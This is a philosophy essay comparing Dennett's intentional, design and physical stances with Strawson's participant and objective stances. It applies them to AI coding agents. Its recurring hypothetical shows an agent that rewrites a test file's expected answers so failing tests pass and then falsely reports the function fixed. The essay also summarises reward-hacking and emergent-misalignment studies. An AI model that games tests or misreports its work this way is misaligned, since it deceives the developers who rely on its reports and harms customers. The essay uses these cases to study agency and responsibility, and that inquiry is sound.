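# Dennett's Predictive Stances and Strawson's Participant and Objective Stances Toward AI

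## Dennett's three stances and Strawson's two

In *Intentional Systems*, Daniel Dennett (1971) distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do, based on its physical make-up, its design, or the beliefs and desires it would rationally act on. In *Freedom and Resentment*, P. F. Strawson (1962) distinguished two ways of relating to another person. One can engage with them, which leaves one open to resentment and gratitude, or stand back to understand and manage them. People can often predict what an AI system will do by asking what it is trying to achieve, but it is much less clear whether anyone has reason to resent the system when it does harm or to thank it when it helps.

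### Predicting a chess computer

Dennett uses the example of a chess-playing computer and asks how an opponent might predict its next move. He calls a strategy for making such predictions a stance. The stance belongs to the predictor, so two people can take different stances toward the same machine, and one person can switch between them.

Taking the *physical stance* means predicting a system's behavior from its physical state and the laws of nature, without assuming anything about what the system is for. One could in principle predict the chess computer's reply by tracing the electrical effects of an opponent's move through every component, but there are too many variables for anyone to do this in practice. People mostly use the physical stance for breakdowns with an obvious cause, such as predicting that the computer will not answer because it has flood water in it. The stance is indispensable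 for malfunctions because neither of the other two can predict them.

The *design stance* ignores most of that physical detail. One predicts a system from what engineers built it to do, or what natural selection shaped it to do, and assumes that it does not malfunction. Someone who has the chess program's code can work out its reply to any move by following the instructions, without knowing anything about the chips. The design can be described at different levels of detail, with transistors, multipliers, or whole routines that generate strategies and test their consequences as its smallest parts. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) gives the example of an alarm clock. Almost anyone can tell when it will ring by glancing at the dial, whether it runs on a spring or a battery. But if the clock is pumped full of liquid helium, that prediction no longer holds, and one has to go back to physics. Complexity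 can also make the design stance impractical. According to Dennett, by 1971 the best chess programs were too complex for even their own designers to predict from the code.

That leaves the *intentional stance*, from which one predicts a system by ascribing beliefs and desires to it and assuming that it acts rationally on them. The opponent asks what the best move would be, given the goals of chess, its rules and the information the computer has about the game, and then predicts that the computer will make that move. *True Believers* turns this into a procedure:

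1. Decide to treat the system as a rational agent.
2. Work out which beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. As a rule of thumb, these are the truths that matter to its interests and that its experience so far has made available.
3. Work out which desires it ought to have, on the same considerations.
4. Predict that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs.

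Suppose a player leaves a knight where the computer could take it, but the computer would then lose a rook a few moves later. The player predicts that the computer will leave the knight alone, reasoning that it knows about the threat to the rook and does not want to lose it. Making this prediction takes a few seconds and requires no knowledge of the code.

Dennett admitted from the start that such predictions are precarious. The player may be wrong about what information the computer has. The position may have no single best move, or the player may be too weak to find it. The program may also contain a flaw that makes it play badly, and someone who assumes it is rational will miss that flaw. In *Mechanism and Responsibility* (1973), Dennett observed that the designers of early chess programs could exploit flaws they knew they had built in, which is a design-stance tactic. An outsider has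 to start by assuming good play and lower the estimate as weaknesses show, as people do with new acquaintances.

Dennett calls anything that the intentional stance predicts successfully an *intentional system*. His wording changed on whether such a system really has beliefs. In 1971 he called doubts about the chess computer's beliefs misplaced, because his definition requires only that one can explain and predict the machine by ascribing beliefs to it. Calling them "belief-analogues" would not change the predictions. In 1981 he defended a stronger thesis, that any system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and in great quantity is a believer in the fullest sense of the word. Anyone who accepts this thesis must also accept that software meeting its condition has beliefs, whereas the 1971 claim commits them only to a method for explaining and predicting the software.

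Neither claim is about how to treat the machine. Dennett wrote that a person can switch stances at will without inconsistency or inhumanity, taking the intentional stance as the computer's opponent, the design stance as its redesigner and the physical stance as its repairman. The success of the intentional stance does not depend on whether the computer is conscious or is a moral agent. He later proposed a fourth stance, the *personal stance*, which adds moral commitment to the intentional stance.

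### Resentment, gratitude and two kinds of plea

Strawson drew his distinction while addressing a different problem. His lecture to the British Academy took up the old dispute over whether blame and punishment lose their justification if determinism is true. Determinism is roughly the thesis that earlier causes fix everything that happens. Strawson thought both sides had overlooked the ordinary feelings people have about one another when they deal with each other directly.

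If someone treads on my hand by accident while trying to help me, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but I will resent it only if he acted out of contempt. Similarly, I am grateful to someone who meant to do me good, but I have no such reason for gratitude if the benefit was a side effect of a plan with some other aim. My reaction in each case depends on the *quality of will*, meaning the good will, ill will or indifference toward others that an action shows.

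*Reactive attitudes* are responses to the quality of a person's will. Strawson's main examples are resentment and gratitude, and he also names forgiveness, hurt feelings and some kinds of love. The counterpart of resentment is indignation when felt on another person's behalf and guilt when felt toward oneself. Strawson thought all these attitudes reflect a demand that people show one another some degree of goodwill or regard. The degree and form we demand depend on the relationship, so we ask more of a friend than of a stranger on a train.

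An injury looks at first as if someone has flouted that demand, and people have two quite different ways of answering the charge.

An *excuse* is a reason not to resent a particular act by someone who can generally be held responsible. Suppose a man on a bus lands on your foot because the driver braked and the passenger behind pushed into him. "He was pushed" shows that the injury need not reflect any lack of regard for you. "He didn't know" and "it was the only way" can excuse an act in the same way. None of these pleas changes the sort of being you take him to be, so you would still resent him for stepping on your foot on purpose.

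An *exemption* is a reason not to resent an agent at all, because of the kind of agent it is. Suppose a two-year-old drops your phone in the bath. She meant to do it and nobody pushed her, so she has no excuse, but people will say "she's only a child". That plea is about her and doesn't change the description of what she did. Strawson put severe mental illness in the same group, along with temporary conditions such as acting under post-hypnotic suggestion. He did not call his two groups of pleas "excuses" and "exemptions", but these are the usual names in later discussion.

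Strawson came to the two stances, which he called attitudes, by considering exemptions. In the *participant stance*, one engages with another person and is open to reactive attitudes toward them. In the *objective stance*, one is detached and sees the other as someone or something to understand, manage, treat or avoid. The objective stance can include fear, pity and even some kinds of love, but not resentment, gratitude or forgiveness. Strawson wrote that if you see someone wholly in this way, "though you may fight him, you cannot quarrel with him".

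Exemption is the usual ground for the objective stance, but people sometimes also take it toward ordinary adults to escape the strain of a relationship, to decide on a policy, or out of curiosity about how someone works. Strawson thought nobody can keep this up for long. He also allowed that the two stances can occur together in one situation, though they are strongly opposed.

Strawson based his answer about determinism on this. People stop resenting a small child because she cannot yet take part in ordinary adult relationships, not because they have concluded that causes determined her behaviour, which would be equally true of everyone else if determinism held. So, on his account, a causal explanation of what an agent did does not exempt the agent. This matters for software, whose workings are entirely causal, but the argument does not fully transfer. Strawson was writing about human beings,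 and he relied on a human commitment to personal relationships that he thought no theory could make people give up. It is an open question how much of that commitment extends to a machine.

Strawson's account also has a gap, because "involvement" in "a human relationship" is too vague to pick out the participant stance. As Beglin (2024) points out in *The Participant Attitude and the Moral Psychology of Responsibility*, parents are deeply involved with their infants but mostly care for and shape them, which is closer to the objective stance. Beglin conveys the participant stance better with examples. When we see someone litter, we feel indignant and may give them a disapproving look, rather than merely noting the behaviour or devising ways to change it. We also take a kind word differently from a good weather report. Jonathan Bennett had earlier tried to make the theory more precise and hoped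 that his failures would provoke Strawson into doing better. Strawson replied that it did not seem to him to matter if "reactive" had no strict definition. He may have been right about dealings between adults, but the vagueness is more of a problem with a new kind of system, where people disagree about whether any relationship exists.

### What each framework is for

Dennett's stances are ways of predicting what something will do, while Strawson's are ways of relating to it. A predictive stance fails if its predictions are false, and the sensible response is to try another one. Predicting someone's behavior accurately does not settle whether to resent them. Someone may foresee a friend's betrayal to the day and resent it no less when it comes. Being unable to predict what a toddler will do is also no reason to resent her.

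### A coding agent that alters its tests

A *language model* is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Its developers have usually trained it further to answer questions and follow instructions. An *AI agent* is a language model that uses tools, such as a browser or a code editor, to pursue a task over many steps. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* describes agents as a major focus of development and adds that models are less reliable on projects with many steps.

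One example will serve throughout. A developer asks a coding agent to fix a function that calculates sales tax on invoices, and to make sure that the project's tests pass. Tests are short programs that run the code and compare its results with the right answers. The agent changes the function several times, but two tests still fail. It then opens the test file, replaces the right answers in those two tests with the wrong figures that the function produces, and reruns the tests. It reports that it has fixed the function and that all tests pass. The developer releases the code, and customers receive incorrect invoices.

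The story is invented, but the behaviour is familiar to researchers, who use the term *reward hacking* when a system scores well on a measure without doing the task that the measure stands in for. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists changing test settings and changing which tests run among the shortcuts open to coding agents. In one of its cases, an agent acknowledged a constraint on modifying tests and still wrote a new file into the test folder. *EvilGenie* (2025) found reward hacking in all three commercial coding agents it examined, even on problems with unambiguous instructions. Reward hacking was far more common where the instructions were ambiguous, although there were only 9 such problems and 145 clear ones. The study found no significant trend over time across its wider set of models, but Anthropic's reasoning models hacked less as they became more capable.

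Altered tests are only one form of the problem. An agent can leave the tests alone and write code that satisfies them and little else. To capture this, *SpecBench* (2026) compares the share of tests that an agent passes on a validation set, which supplies the feedback during the work, with its share on a held-out set:

Δ = s_val − s_test

An agent that passes every validation test but only 70% of the held-out tests has a gap of 0.3. If the work is sound, the gap should be zero. In the study, the gap grew with task complexity, so passing the validation tests was weaker evidence of sound work on long tasks, which developers are least likely to check by hand.

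The developer with the invoices wants to know what the agent will do next time. She may predict it best by supposing that it wants the tests to pass and believes that editing them is the quickest way. She may also feel cheated. Does taking the intentional stance, by seriously ascribing beliefs and desires to the agent, commit someone to reactive attitudes such as resentment of what it did? And can a system call for the intentional stance without being a fit target of resentment?

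## Predicting a language model from the physical, design and intentional stances

The developer with the wrong invoices has another job for the coding agent next week, and she wants to know whether it will edit the tests again. She can try to predict this from any of Dennett's three stances, which require very different knowledge and fail in different cases.

### Predicting from the internal state

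A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses its *weights*, billions of numbers set during training, to compute a probability for every possible next token from the text so far. The surrounding software picks one token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process. To predict the agent from the physical stance in Dennett's strict sense, the developer would have to trace the electrical state of the chips that do this calculation. In practice, the stance helps her only with breakdowns, such as a power cut at the data centre halfway through the job.

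Researchers who want to predict a model from its internal state usually look at its *activations*, the numbers it computes on the way to each token. A description of the activations leaves out the chips, so strictly speaking it belongs to a very low level of the design stance, like a description of the chess computer in terms of its multipliers. But activations play the role of physical states in Dennett's scheme, because researchers predict from the system's current state without asking what it is for. The number of activations is daunting. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, give the example of Llama 3 70B, which they describe as at least 20 times smaller than frontier systems. A hundred tokens into a text, that model uses 64,000 separate links to earlier tokens to predict the next one, and each link carries 128 numbers, for a total of about 8 million.

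To make sense of all this, interpretability researchers look for *features*, which are directions in the space of activations that correspond to concepts. Beckmann and Butlin discuss a test in which Claude had to write a line rhyming with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude's line ended in "rabbit", and a feature for that word was already active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the new line. Similarly, a feature for changing the test file might become active while the coding agent is still writing about the tax function, which would give the developer some warning.

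She would still have to work out what the feature meant. A feature for "test file" might belong to a plan to edit the file or to a reminder to leave it alone. The Decoder reports that the philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes finding concepts inside a network, such as "bridge", from finding attitudes, such as the belief that the bridge is red or the desire to win. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* lists Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions for calling an internal representation a belief. One is accuracy, meaning that the representation should be true in cases where we would expect the system to have true beliefs. Applying that condition requires a view about what the system ought to believe given what it has encountered, and forming that view is a step in the intentional stance.

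### Predicting from the training

To use the design stance, the developer needs to know how the agent's makers trained it, what standing instructions it has and which tools it can use. The underlying model learned to continue text, so she can expect the agent to write code that looks like the code already in the project. If she also learns that its makers trained it further by rewarding it whenever a project's tests passed, she can predict that it will run the tests after every change and keep going until they pass. If they rewarded it regardless of how it got the tests to pass, she can also predict the shortcut.

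It is not obvious what counts as a malfunction in a trained system. If the makers built a coding agent to write correct code, then editing the tests is a malfunction, and the design stance cannot predict it. But training may have selected for this behaviour, in which case nothing has gone wrong in the mechanism. A coding agent's design can depart from what its makers intended far more than an alarm clock's does, so the developer will probably predict the agent's behaviour better from the reward used in training than from how the product is advertised.

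Knowing how a model was trained is often not enough to predict its behavior. As Beckmann and Butlin recount, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The resulting model gave broadly misaligned answers, including anti-human views and violent recommendations, to 50% of evaluation questions unrelated to code, while models trained on secure code gave no such answers. The researchers discovered this by accident when one of them asked the model about its alignment.

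Later work found a mechanism. Models contain *persona vectors*, directions in the activations that correspond to character traits, and training on insecure code pushes the model along an "evil" one. This shift is easier to learn than the narrow habit alone. Researchers can induce the misaligned answers by adding activation along that direction and suppress them by subtracting it. This finding can now inform design-stance predictions. But much design knowledge about language models consists of quirks like this one, which people discovered after the fact, and a new version of the model may have different quirks.

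### Predicting from the aims

To use the intentional stance, the developer needs to know only what she asked for, which files the agent has opened and what its tools allow. Following Dennett's procedure, she credits the agent with the beliefs that two tests fail, that the right answers are in a certain file and that it can write to that file. She also credits it with a desire for the tests to pass, because she asked for that. She predicts that the agent will change the file if its repairs to the function keep failing.

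This takes her a minute, and she can do it for situations she has never seen. If she makes the test file read-only, she expects the agent to look for another way to reach the same goal. It might tell the test software to skip the two tests, or write a function that returns the expected figures for just those two invoices.

However, she has picked only one of several desires that would fit the agent's behavior. An agent that wants correct invoices behaves just like one that wants passing tests as long as its repairs succeed. To tell them apart, she could lock the tests and set a task that the agent cannot complete honestly. An agent that wants correct invoices should then report that it has failed, one that wants passing tests should look for a way around the lock, and one that mainly wants to report success may claim that the tests pass without having run them.

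We can ask people what they want. Dennett calls a person's unforced word the very best evidence of what they want, partly because declaring a desire gives someone who keeps their word an interest in satisfying exactly that desire. A coding agent's word is weaker evidence. The agent in *The Verification Horizon*, for example, acknowledged a constraint and then broke it.

The intentional stance is also weak at explaining some errors. Dennett holds that a false belief needs a special history, consisting mainly of true beliefs. For example, someone believes a falsehood because Jones told him so, and he is right that Jones told him and that Jones is clever. If the agent uses an old tax rate because a comment in the code gives that rate, we can easily describe such a history. But if it calls a library function that does not exist, just after reading the full list of the library's functions, no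 ordinary history of belief explains the error. The design stance offers a more useful explanation, which is that a system trained to continue text has produced a likely-looking name.

The intentional stance also fails when behaviour changes for no reason an agent could have. If the agent edits the tests after being told "make sure the tests pass" but leaves them alone after being told "please ensure that all tests pass", no difference in its beliefs or desires explains the change.

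### What the Martian misses

The aims may exist only in the developer's head, as a convenience for people who cannot do the arithmetic. Dennett faced a version of this objection from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who imagined Martians so intelligent that we are to them as thermostats are to engineers. These Martians predict everything people do from physics and never need to ascribe a belief to anyone. If we are believers only to observers with our own limitations, then whether someone has beliefs seems to depend on who is observing them.

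Dennett answers that we are free to take the intentional stance or not, but whether it would succeed is an objective fact. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians can predict the exact motions of his fingers and vibrations of his vocal cords. If that is all they see, they miss that countless other motions, even by other people, would have had the same effect on the market. Dennett also imagines a prediction contest. An Earthling hears a woman's side of a phone call and gathers that her husband will be home within the hour with his boss and a bottle of wine, so he predicts that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating the whole drive, including the slowing down at one junction that keeps the car from crashing, so the Earthling's success looks like magic to him.

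An engineer can come fairly close to the Martian's position with a language model. She can run a copy of the model on the same text and see the exact edit it makes, subject only to the randomness in the choice of tokens. But the run doesn't show that this edit belongs with skipping the tests and writing special code for two invoices, since the three actions look quite different as text. If she ascribes to the agent a desire to pass tests, she can see what the actions have in common and expect one of them when she blocks another.

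In 1991 Dennett put the idea in terms of "real patterns". Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, explain that he counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is more efficient than the "bit map", a complete record of every element. They mention the gliders in John Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose cells turn on and off by simple rules. A glider is a small shape that travels across the grid, and one can predict where it will be without working out the state of every cell.

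The criterion excludes some things, such as Dennett's example of the lectern in his lecture room. One could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and it does stay put. But anyone who says this already knows the lectern will stay put and has chosen the belief and desire to match, so the ascription adds no predictive power, whereas the developer's does.

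Dennett also accepted that the patterns are imperfect. He thought that when people deceive themselves or hold contradictory beliefs, there may be no fact about exactly which beliefs they have, and two rival interpretations may fit their behavior equally well. Similarly, a coding agent whose treatment of tests depends on the wording of the request may have no settled desire about the tests.

### Scoring "agent" against "device"

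If predictive success is objective, it should be measurable. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) built an early formal test in *Agents and Devices*, which compares two kinds of description of the same behaviour. A "device" is a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and an "agent" is something that acts, mostly efficiently, toward a goal. Neither label tells us how the system works inside. The network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo only reacts to the position on the board, but "it wants to win at Go" is a much shorter description than the list of its weights. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the room near this temperature" are about equally simple.

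Their test asks how probable the observed behaviour is under each kind of description and then applies Bayes' rule:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(behaviour | agent) / P(behaviour | device)

They tried it on a triangle that moves around a small grid with four coloured balloons, each a possible goal. A "device" reacts only to its last move and to whatever is in front of it. Starting from even odds, the test favoured "device" by hundreds of millions to one when the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, and "agent" by more than 900 to one when it ran directly to the magenta balloon. The triangle still counted as an "agent" when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough. When it set off toward one balloon and then turned to another, it counted as a "device" if the model allowed agents only one goal, and as an "agent" if the model allowed them to switch goals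 occasionally.

The developer can do a rough version of this by hand. All the numbers here are invented. She starts at odds of 1 to 20 against "agent", because she thinks most of what software does is better described as reaction. She then sees five detours that serve the goal of passing the tests, such as installing a missing library and going back to the failing test. She gives each detour a probability of 0.8 under "agent" and 0.3 under "device":

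1/20 × (0.8/0.3)^5 ≈ 6.7

The odds are now about 6.7 to 1 for "agent". Next she rewords the request in ways that make no difference to the task, and on two occasions the agent changes what it does. She gives each such change a probability of 0.2 under "agent" and 0.7 under "device":

6.7 × (0.2/0.7)^2 ≈ 0.55

At odds of 0.55 to 1, she should slightly favour "device" again. Two lapses have cancelled most of the evidence from five successes, because a pointless change of behaviour counts strongly against a steady aim.

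Her answer depends on two assumptions. The first is that the observations are independent, given either "agent" or "device". If all five detours come from one habit, she has counted the same evidence five times. The second, more serious assumption is that a rather simple kind of device is the right alternative to "agent". Suppose she replaces it with a good design-stance description, on which the system repeats whatever sequences of steps earned reward in training. That might raise the probability of each detour under "device" to 0.7. The five detours would then leave the odds of "agent" to "device" at about 1 to 10, even before the rewording. Orseau and colleagues explicitly leave the design stance out of their comparison. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), which gives a formal account of when a system counts as pursuing a goal with incomplete information, also leaves it out.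 For language models, a comparison between the intentional and design stances would be the most useful one.

Kenton and colleagues instead proposed a causal criterion in *Discovering Agents* (2022). Roughly, an agent is a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. One could test the coding agent by having the test software reject any altered file. If the agent then stops altering files, its earlier edits depended on what they achieved. MacDermott and colleagues returned to prediction in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024). Their measure is based on how well one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming it has a particular utility function, a numerical scale of how much it values each outcome.

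A system can fail at a task because it lacks the ability. To account for this, the more recent *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares what a model achieves with what it could achieve if it made full use of its capabilities. A score of 1 means full use, and a score of 0 means the model did no better than random. Suppose the coding agent has the skills to repair eight functions and random changes would repair none. If it repairs six, it scores 0.75. A weak agent that does its best scores 1 even if it fails the task, which can help the developer avoid assuming that an agent that fails was not really trying.

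In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied the behaviour and activations of the language model GPT-OSS-20B as it steered through small mazes toward a goal square. Rotating or mirroring a maze made no significant difference to its performance, so in this case it passed a test much like the rewording one. The model also fetched a key whenever it needed one to open a door. But when the researchers removed the door and left the key, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its inefficient moves were toward the key. A design-stance explanation, perhaps that keys usually matter in the puzzles people write about, seems more natural than saying that the model wants keys.

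Arghal and colleagues could recover a rough map of the maze from the model's activations, including the model's position and the goal, and some of the moves it was about to make. The model's actions broadly fitted that map. This method can help distinguish an agent that has a mistaken map from one that is not trying to reach the goal, which is not always possible from behaviour alone. The evidence comes from one fairly small model in mazes it could see completely, which is very different from working on a software project.

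Researchers also disagree about what such tests could establish. According to Arghal and colleagues, *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that behavioural measures falter when goals are coarse or underspecified, as they are in most requests to a coding agent. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) and its sequel develop a mathematics of treating systems "as if" they were agents, and deliberately include thermostats. The conditions for reading a system as updating its beliefs consistently are fairly weak. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) adds that many such readings generally fit the same system, and expresses doubt that agents and non-agents can be told apart in principle. This is compatible with Dennett's view, which requires some readings to predict much better than others but doesn't require a sharp border between agents and non-agents.

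### Whether it is only shorthand

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warned against taking intentional language too seriously. Saying that a phone "thinks we're in the car park" is harmless because everyone understands it as shorthand. With language models, he thought, the shorthand is easier to mistake for a literal description, because they behave so much like humans while working so differently. He recommended repeatedly recalling that the model produces likely continuations of text. On his account, a model does the same thing when it completes "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong" as when it completes "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star".

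His own examples show why it is hard to keep intentional vocabulary as only a shorthand. He notes that telling a model to "think step by step" can improve its reasoning. People do ask coding agents to get it right next time, and sometimes this works. Unlike with a watch, the vocabulary then helps people decide what to type.

Shanahan's deeper objection is that a model has no access to a reality it could check its words against. He aimed this at the bare model and at simple question-answering systems, and allowed that a larger system might be different. Dennett had made the related point that a simple thermostat has no real beliefs about heat, because the same mechanism could control the water in a tank. If it gains eyes, ears, some knowledge of geography and the ability to buy fuel, its internal states come to be about the particular room it is in and that room's temperature, because the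 system would no longer work anywhere else. A coding agent that opens files, runs programs and reacts to the results has moved some way in that direction, but its contact with the world is still narrow. In the invoice case, the agent could check its work only against a file that it was able to rewrite.

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, defend attributing beliefs and desires to language models by examining their internal representations and dispositions to act. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, instead treats talk with chatbots as a kind of make-believe. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, is closer to Shanahan but goes further. He calls it a category mistake to ascribe agency to a language model, however capable it becomes, because only the human in a conversation undertakes commitments and answers for them. On his view, no behaviour could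 show otherwise, because agency depends on having a position in a practice where others can challenge and sanction you. Even if he is right, the developer's forecasts are unaffected, because she only needs a description that predicts the next edit, and a system with no standing in any practice can still be predictable by its aims.

### Which thing has the aims

This section has so far referred to "the agent" as if it were one thing, but Beckmann and Butlin point out that even people who regard a model's beliefs as a useful fiction have to decide what to ascribe them to.

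The intentional stance works poorly for a model's weights, because the same weights can produce a patient tutor in one conversation and a villain in another, and no single set of beliefs and desires predicts both well. Keeling and Street conclude that the model by itself is at best predictable from the design or physical stance. The intentional stance works no better for the hardware, since one conversation may move between data centres in different states and each chip handles many conversations at once.

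Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we talk to "quasi-agents". A quasi-agent has quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, meaning that we can interpret its behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires, whether or not it really has them. He ties each quasi-agent to a thread, the running memory of one conversation. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, complains that this concentrates on the mechanics and largely sidesteps what people are interacting with. The mechanics do affect prediction, for example when a service switches models mid-conversation. Chalmers thinks the same quasi-agent continues, while Beckmann and Butlin think a new one takes over, because the new model cannot use the old one's stored activations and has to reread the transcript. If the old model had been planning to end a rhyming line with "rabbit", the new one might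 end it with "habit". They therefore favour the *virtual instance*, which is one model running one conversation on whatever hardware. Moving to another server does not end it, since the same model rebuilds nearly the same activations from the transcript. In the coding case, the developer should expect a change of model to preserve whatever the agent has written down but perhaps lose its unwritten plans.

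The philosopher Jonathan Birch rejects all these candidates. Each step of a conversation is a separate event, possibly in a different data centre, and he thinks a written record connects these events far too weakly to make one lasting mind. He therefore considers the companion who seems to be there throughout an illusion. Keeling and Street reply that the beliefs and desires belong instead to a *character*, which emerges in the exchange between the user and one or more models.

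Keeling and Street test this against a game of Dungeons and Dragons in which Roberta plays the Ruthless Queen and Callum plays Cadenza the Bard. One can predict the game by ascribing desires to the Queen and the Bard, but ascribing desires only to Roberta and Callum works at least as well, and better when someone steps out of character to argue about the rules, so there are two minds at the table, not four. They argue that a chatbot has no underlying player with a coherent psychology of its own, so the character is the best thing to ascribe a psychology to.

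They contrast this with Wilson, the volleyball that a castaway named Chuck befriends in the film *Cast Away*. People readily see minds in things, as psychologists have studied experimentally, but this is no evidence that doing so helps predict anything. If Chuck's brother joined him on the island and both predicted Wilson's behaviour from its supposed thoughts, their predictions would have no reason to converge, whereas two people testing the same chatbot can correct their forecasts against its answers.

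Keeling and Street argue only that this is plausible, and they do not defend the theory of belief it relies on. Their Dungeons and Dragons test raises a difficulty. Some prompts make a chatbot abandon its character altogether, as when Roberta stops being the Queen, and predicting this requires knowing about the underlying model. Whether or not the model has a mind, the character is a good guide to the chatbot's behavior only while the model keeps it up. Shanahan later wrote of models that role-play a whole distribution of characters at once, which makes it even harder to say whose aims one is ascribing.

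Some characters are more stable than this suggests. Beckmann and Butlin describe work by Lu and colleagues, who had three open models play 275 roles, such as analyst and ghost, and compared the activations. A few directions accounted for most of the differences between roles in one model, but it took 19 to account for 70% in another. In all three, the main direction ran from the default helpful assistant to figures such as ghosts and demons. Other researchers found a direction that tracks how much a model favours a task. In the default assistant, it responds strongly to creative writing and weakly to writing a phishing email, but in the "evil" persona it responds strongly to phishing. The preference therefore seems to belong to the persona rather than the weights. Beckmann and Butlin add two candidates alongside the virtual instance for this reason, a persona within one conversation and a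 persona of one model across many conversations.

Next week's job will be a new conversation. If the agent is a thread or a virtual instance, the developer will be working with a different one, and it will have no record of the invoices unless someone has saved notes. What happened last time is still good evidence, because the same model will take on the same assistant persona under similar instructions. To predict next week's job, she should therefore attribute the aims to the persona that recurs across conversations. To predict what the agent will do within a session, she should look at that particular conversation, since the agent's next step depends on which files it has read and which repairs have failed. If the vendor changes the model before next week, much of her evidence will be out of date, even if the product keeps its name.

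## How the predictive stances line up with engagement and detachment

Dennett compared the two frameworks in section IV of *Mechanism and Responsibility* (1973) and thought that Strawson had drawn much the same distinction as his own but had brought morality into it too early. If the two distinctions coincide, the developer leaves the objective stance as soon as she predicts her coding agent from its aims, but if they don't, she can predict it that way and stay fully detached.

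### Dennett's reading of Strawson

Dennett came to Strawson through the brain scientist Donald MacKay, who distinguished a "personal" from a "mechanical" aspect of some systems. MacKay held that we decide which aspect to deal with rather than discover it. In his view, once we deal with a body named Joe at the personal level, Joe has claims on us, and we may no longer tamper with his brain or take his body apart. Dennett thought Strawson's contrast between the participant and objective stances was much the same idea in a different context.

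Dennett then objected that MacKay had merged the choice to predict a system from its beliefs and desires instead of its mechanism with the choice to commit oneself to it morally, as to a person. Dennett thought the first choice was not a moral one. He saw nothing monstrous in dismantling a chess computer, "or even the robot with whom one has long conversations". He allowed that someone who has taken the intentional stance might often find moral commitment psychologically irresistible, but he considered it a logically separate step. His example is a hunter who stalks a tiger by thinking what he would do if someone were hunting him. The hunter ascribes beliefs and desires to the tiger, perhaps very successfully, but it would be hard to accuse him of contradicting himself when he shoots it.

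Dennett introduced the personal stance to mark this extra step. It presupposes the intentional stance, because one cannot hold something responsible without supposing that it believes and wants things. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, quotes him as saying that if people can never truly be said to want or believe, they can never truly be said to act responsibly. The intentional stance does not presuppose the design or physical stance in this way, since one can play against a chess computer without knowing anything about its code or chips.

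Dennett described Strawson's objective stance as "my design or physical stances". He repeated Strawson's point that this stance can include pity and some kinds of love, and compared that love to a gardener's care for his flowers or a miser's for his coins. He thought neither kind of care could amount to moral commitment, because neither man ascribes beliefs or desires to what he cares for.

If the objective stance consists of the design and physical stances, the tiger hunter takes neither the personal stance nor the objective one. He has no moral commitment to the tiger, which rules out the personal stance, and he predicts it from its beliefs and desires, which rules out the design and physical stances. Strawson's own description of the objective stance fits the hunter much better, since he fights the tiger but has no quarrel with it.

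### Negotiating with someone and reasoning with him

The equation also conflicts with a passage Dennett quotes. Strawson wrote that if your attitude toward someone is wholly objective, you may fight him, talk to him and "even negotiate with him", but you can at most pretend to quarrel or reason with him.

The objective stance can include the intentional one. Suppose a man has taken hostages in a bank, and a police negotiator offers him food if he releases two of them. The offer can work only if he wants the food, believes that she will deliver it and sees that releasing the two hostages is the way to get it. If she learns that he suspects the food is drugged, she has to offer something else. She is taking the intentional stance, and she may also be entirely detached, with no interest in the man beyond getting everyone out alive.

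In *Reactivity and Refuge*, Mason explains that the negotiator needs only incentives and doesn't have to claim a right to anything. If someone is standing on your hand, you could pay him to move, or describe your pain so vividly that he moves to relieve his own distress. Both give him a reason to move, but neither reason depends on your having a right to be free of his foot. Pushing his foot away would bypass his will altogether. But if you demand that he get off, you expect him to recognise that you are entitled to make the demand. Mason understands quarrelling as pressing claims of this kind, which the other person can either comply with or try to refute.

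Some dealings are a form of training, in which one person hands out rewards and never considers what the other thinks. The hostage negotiator cannot rely on a trained response, because her offer has to work the first time, on a man whom nobody has ever rewarded for releasing hostages. Treating detached negotiation as training therefore fails as a defense of Dennett's equation.

Near the end of his paper, Dennett writes that until fairly recently, the only well-known and generally effective way to get people to do what you wanted was to treat them as persons. You might threaten, trick or bribe them, but even these methods exploited their rationality. He contrasts them with brainwashing and subliminal advertising, which rely on the design stance. A blackmailer therefore predicts his victim from the intentional stance, but he handles her in his own interests, which is one way Strawson describes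 treating someone objectively.

Dennett also writes that "Reason, not regard, is what sets off the Intentional from the mechanistic." Regard is what people demand of one another in the participant stance, so by this formula he and Strawson draw different distinctions. The difference is easy to miss because both distinctions involve "reasoning". The negotiator reasons *about* the hostage-taker when she works out what he will conclude from her offer. To reason *with* him, she would have to tell him her own view and let his answer count for or against it. *The objective stance and the boundary problem* (Bagnoli, 2021) presents both of Strawson's stances as ways of relating to others as agents, which would make little sense if the objective stance left out everything a person believes and wants.

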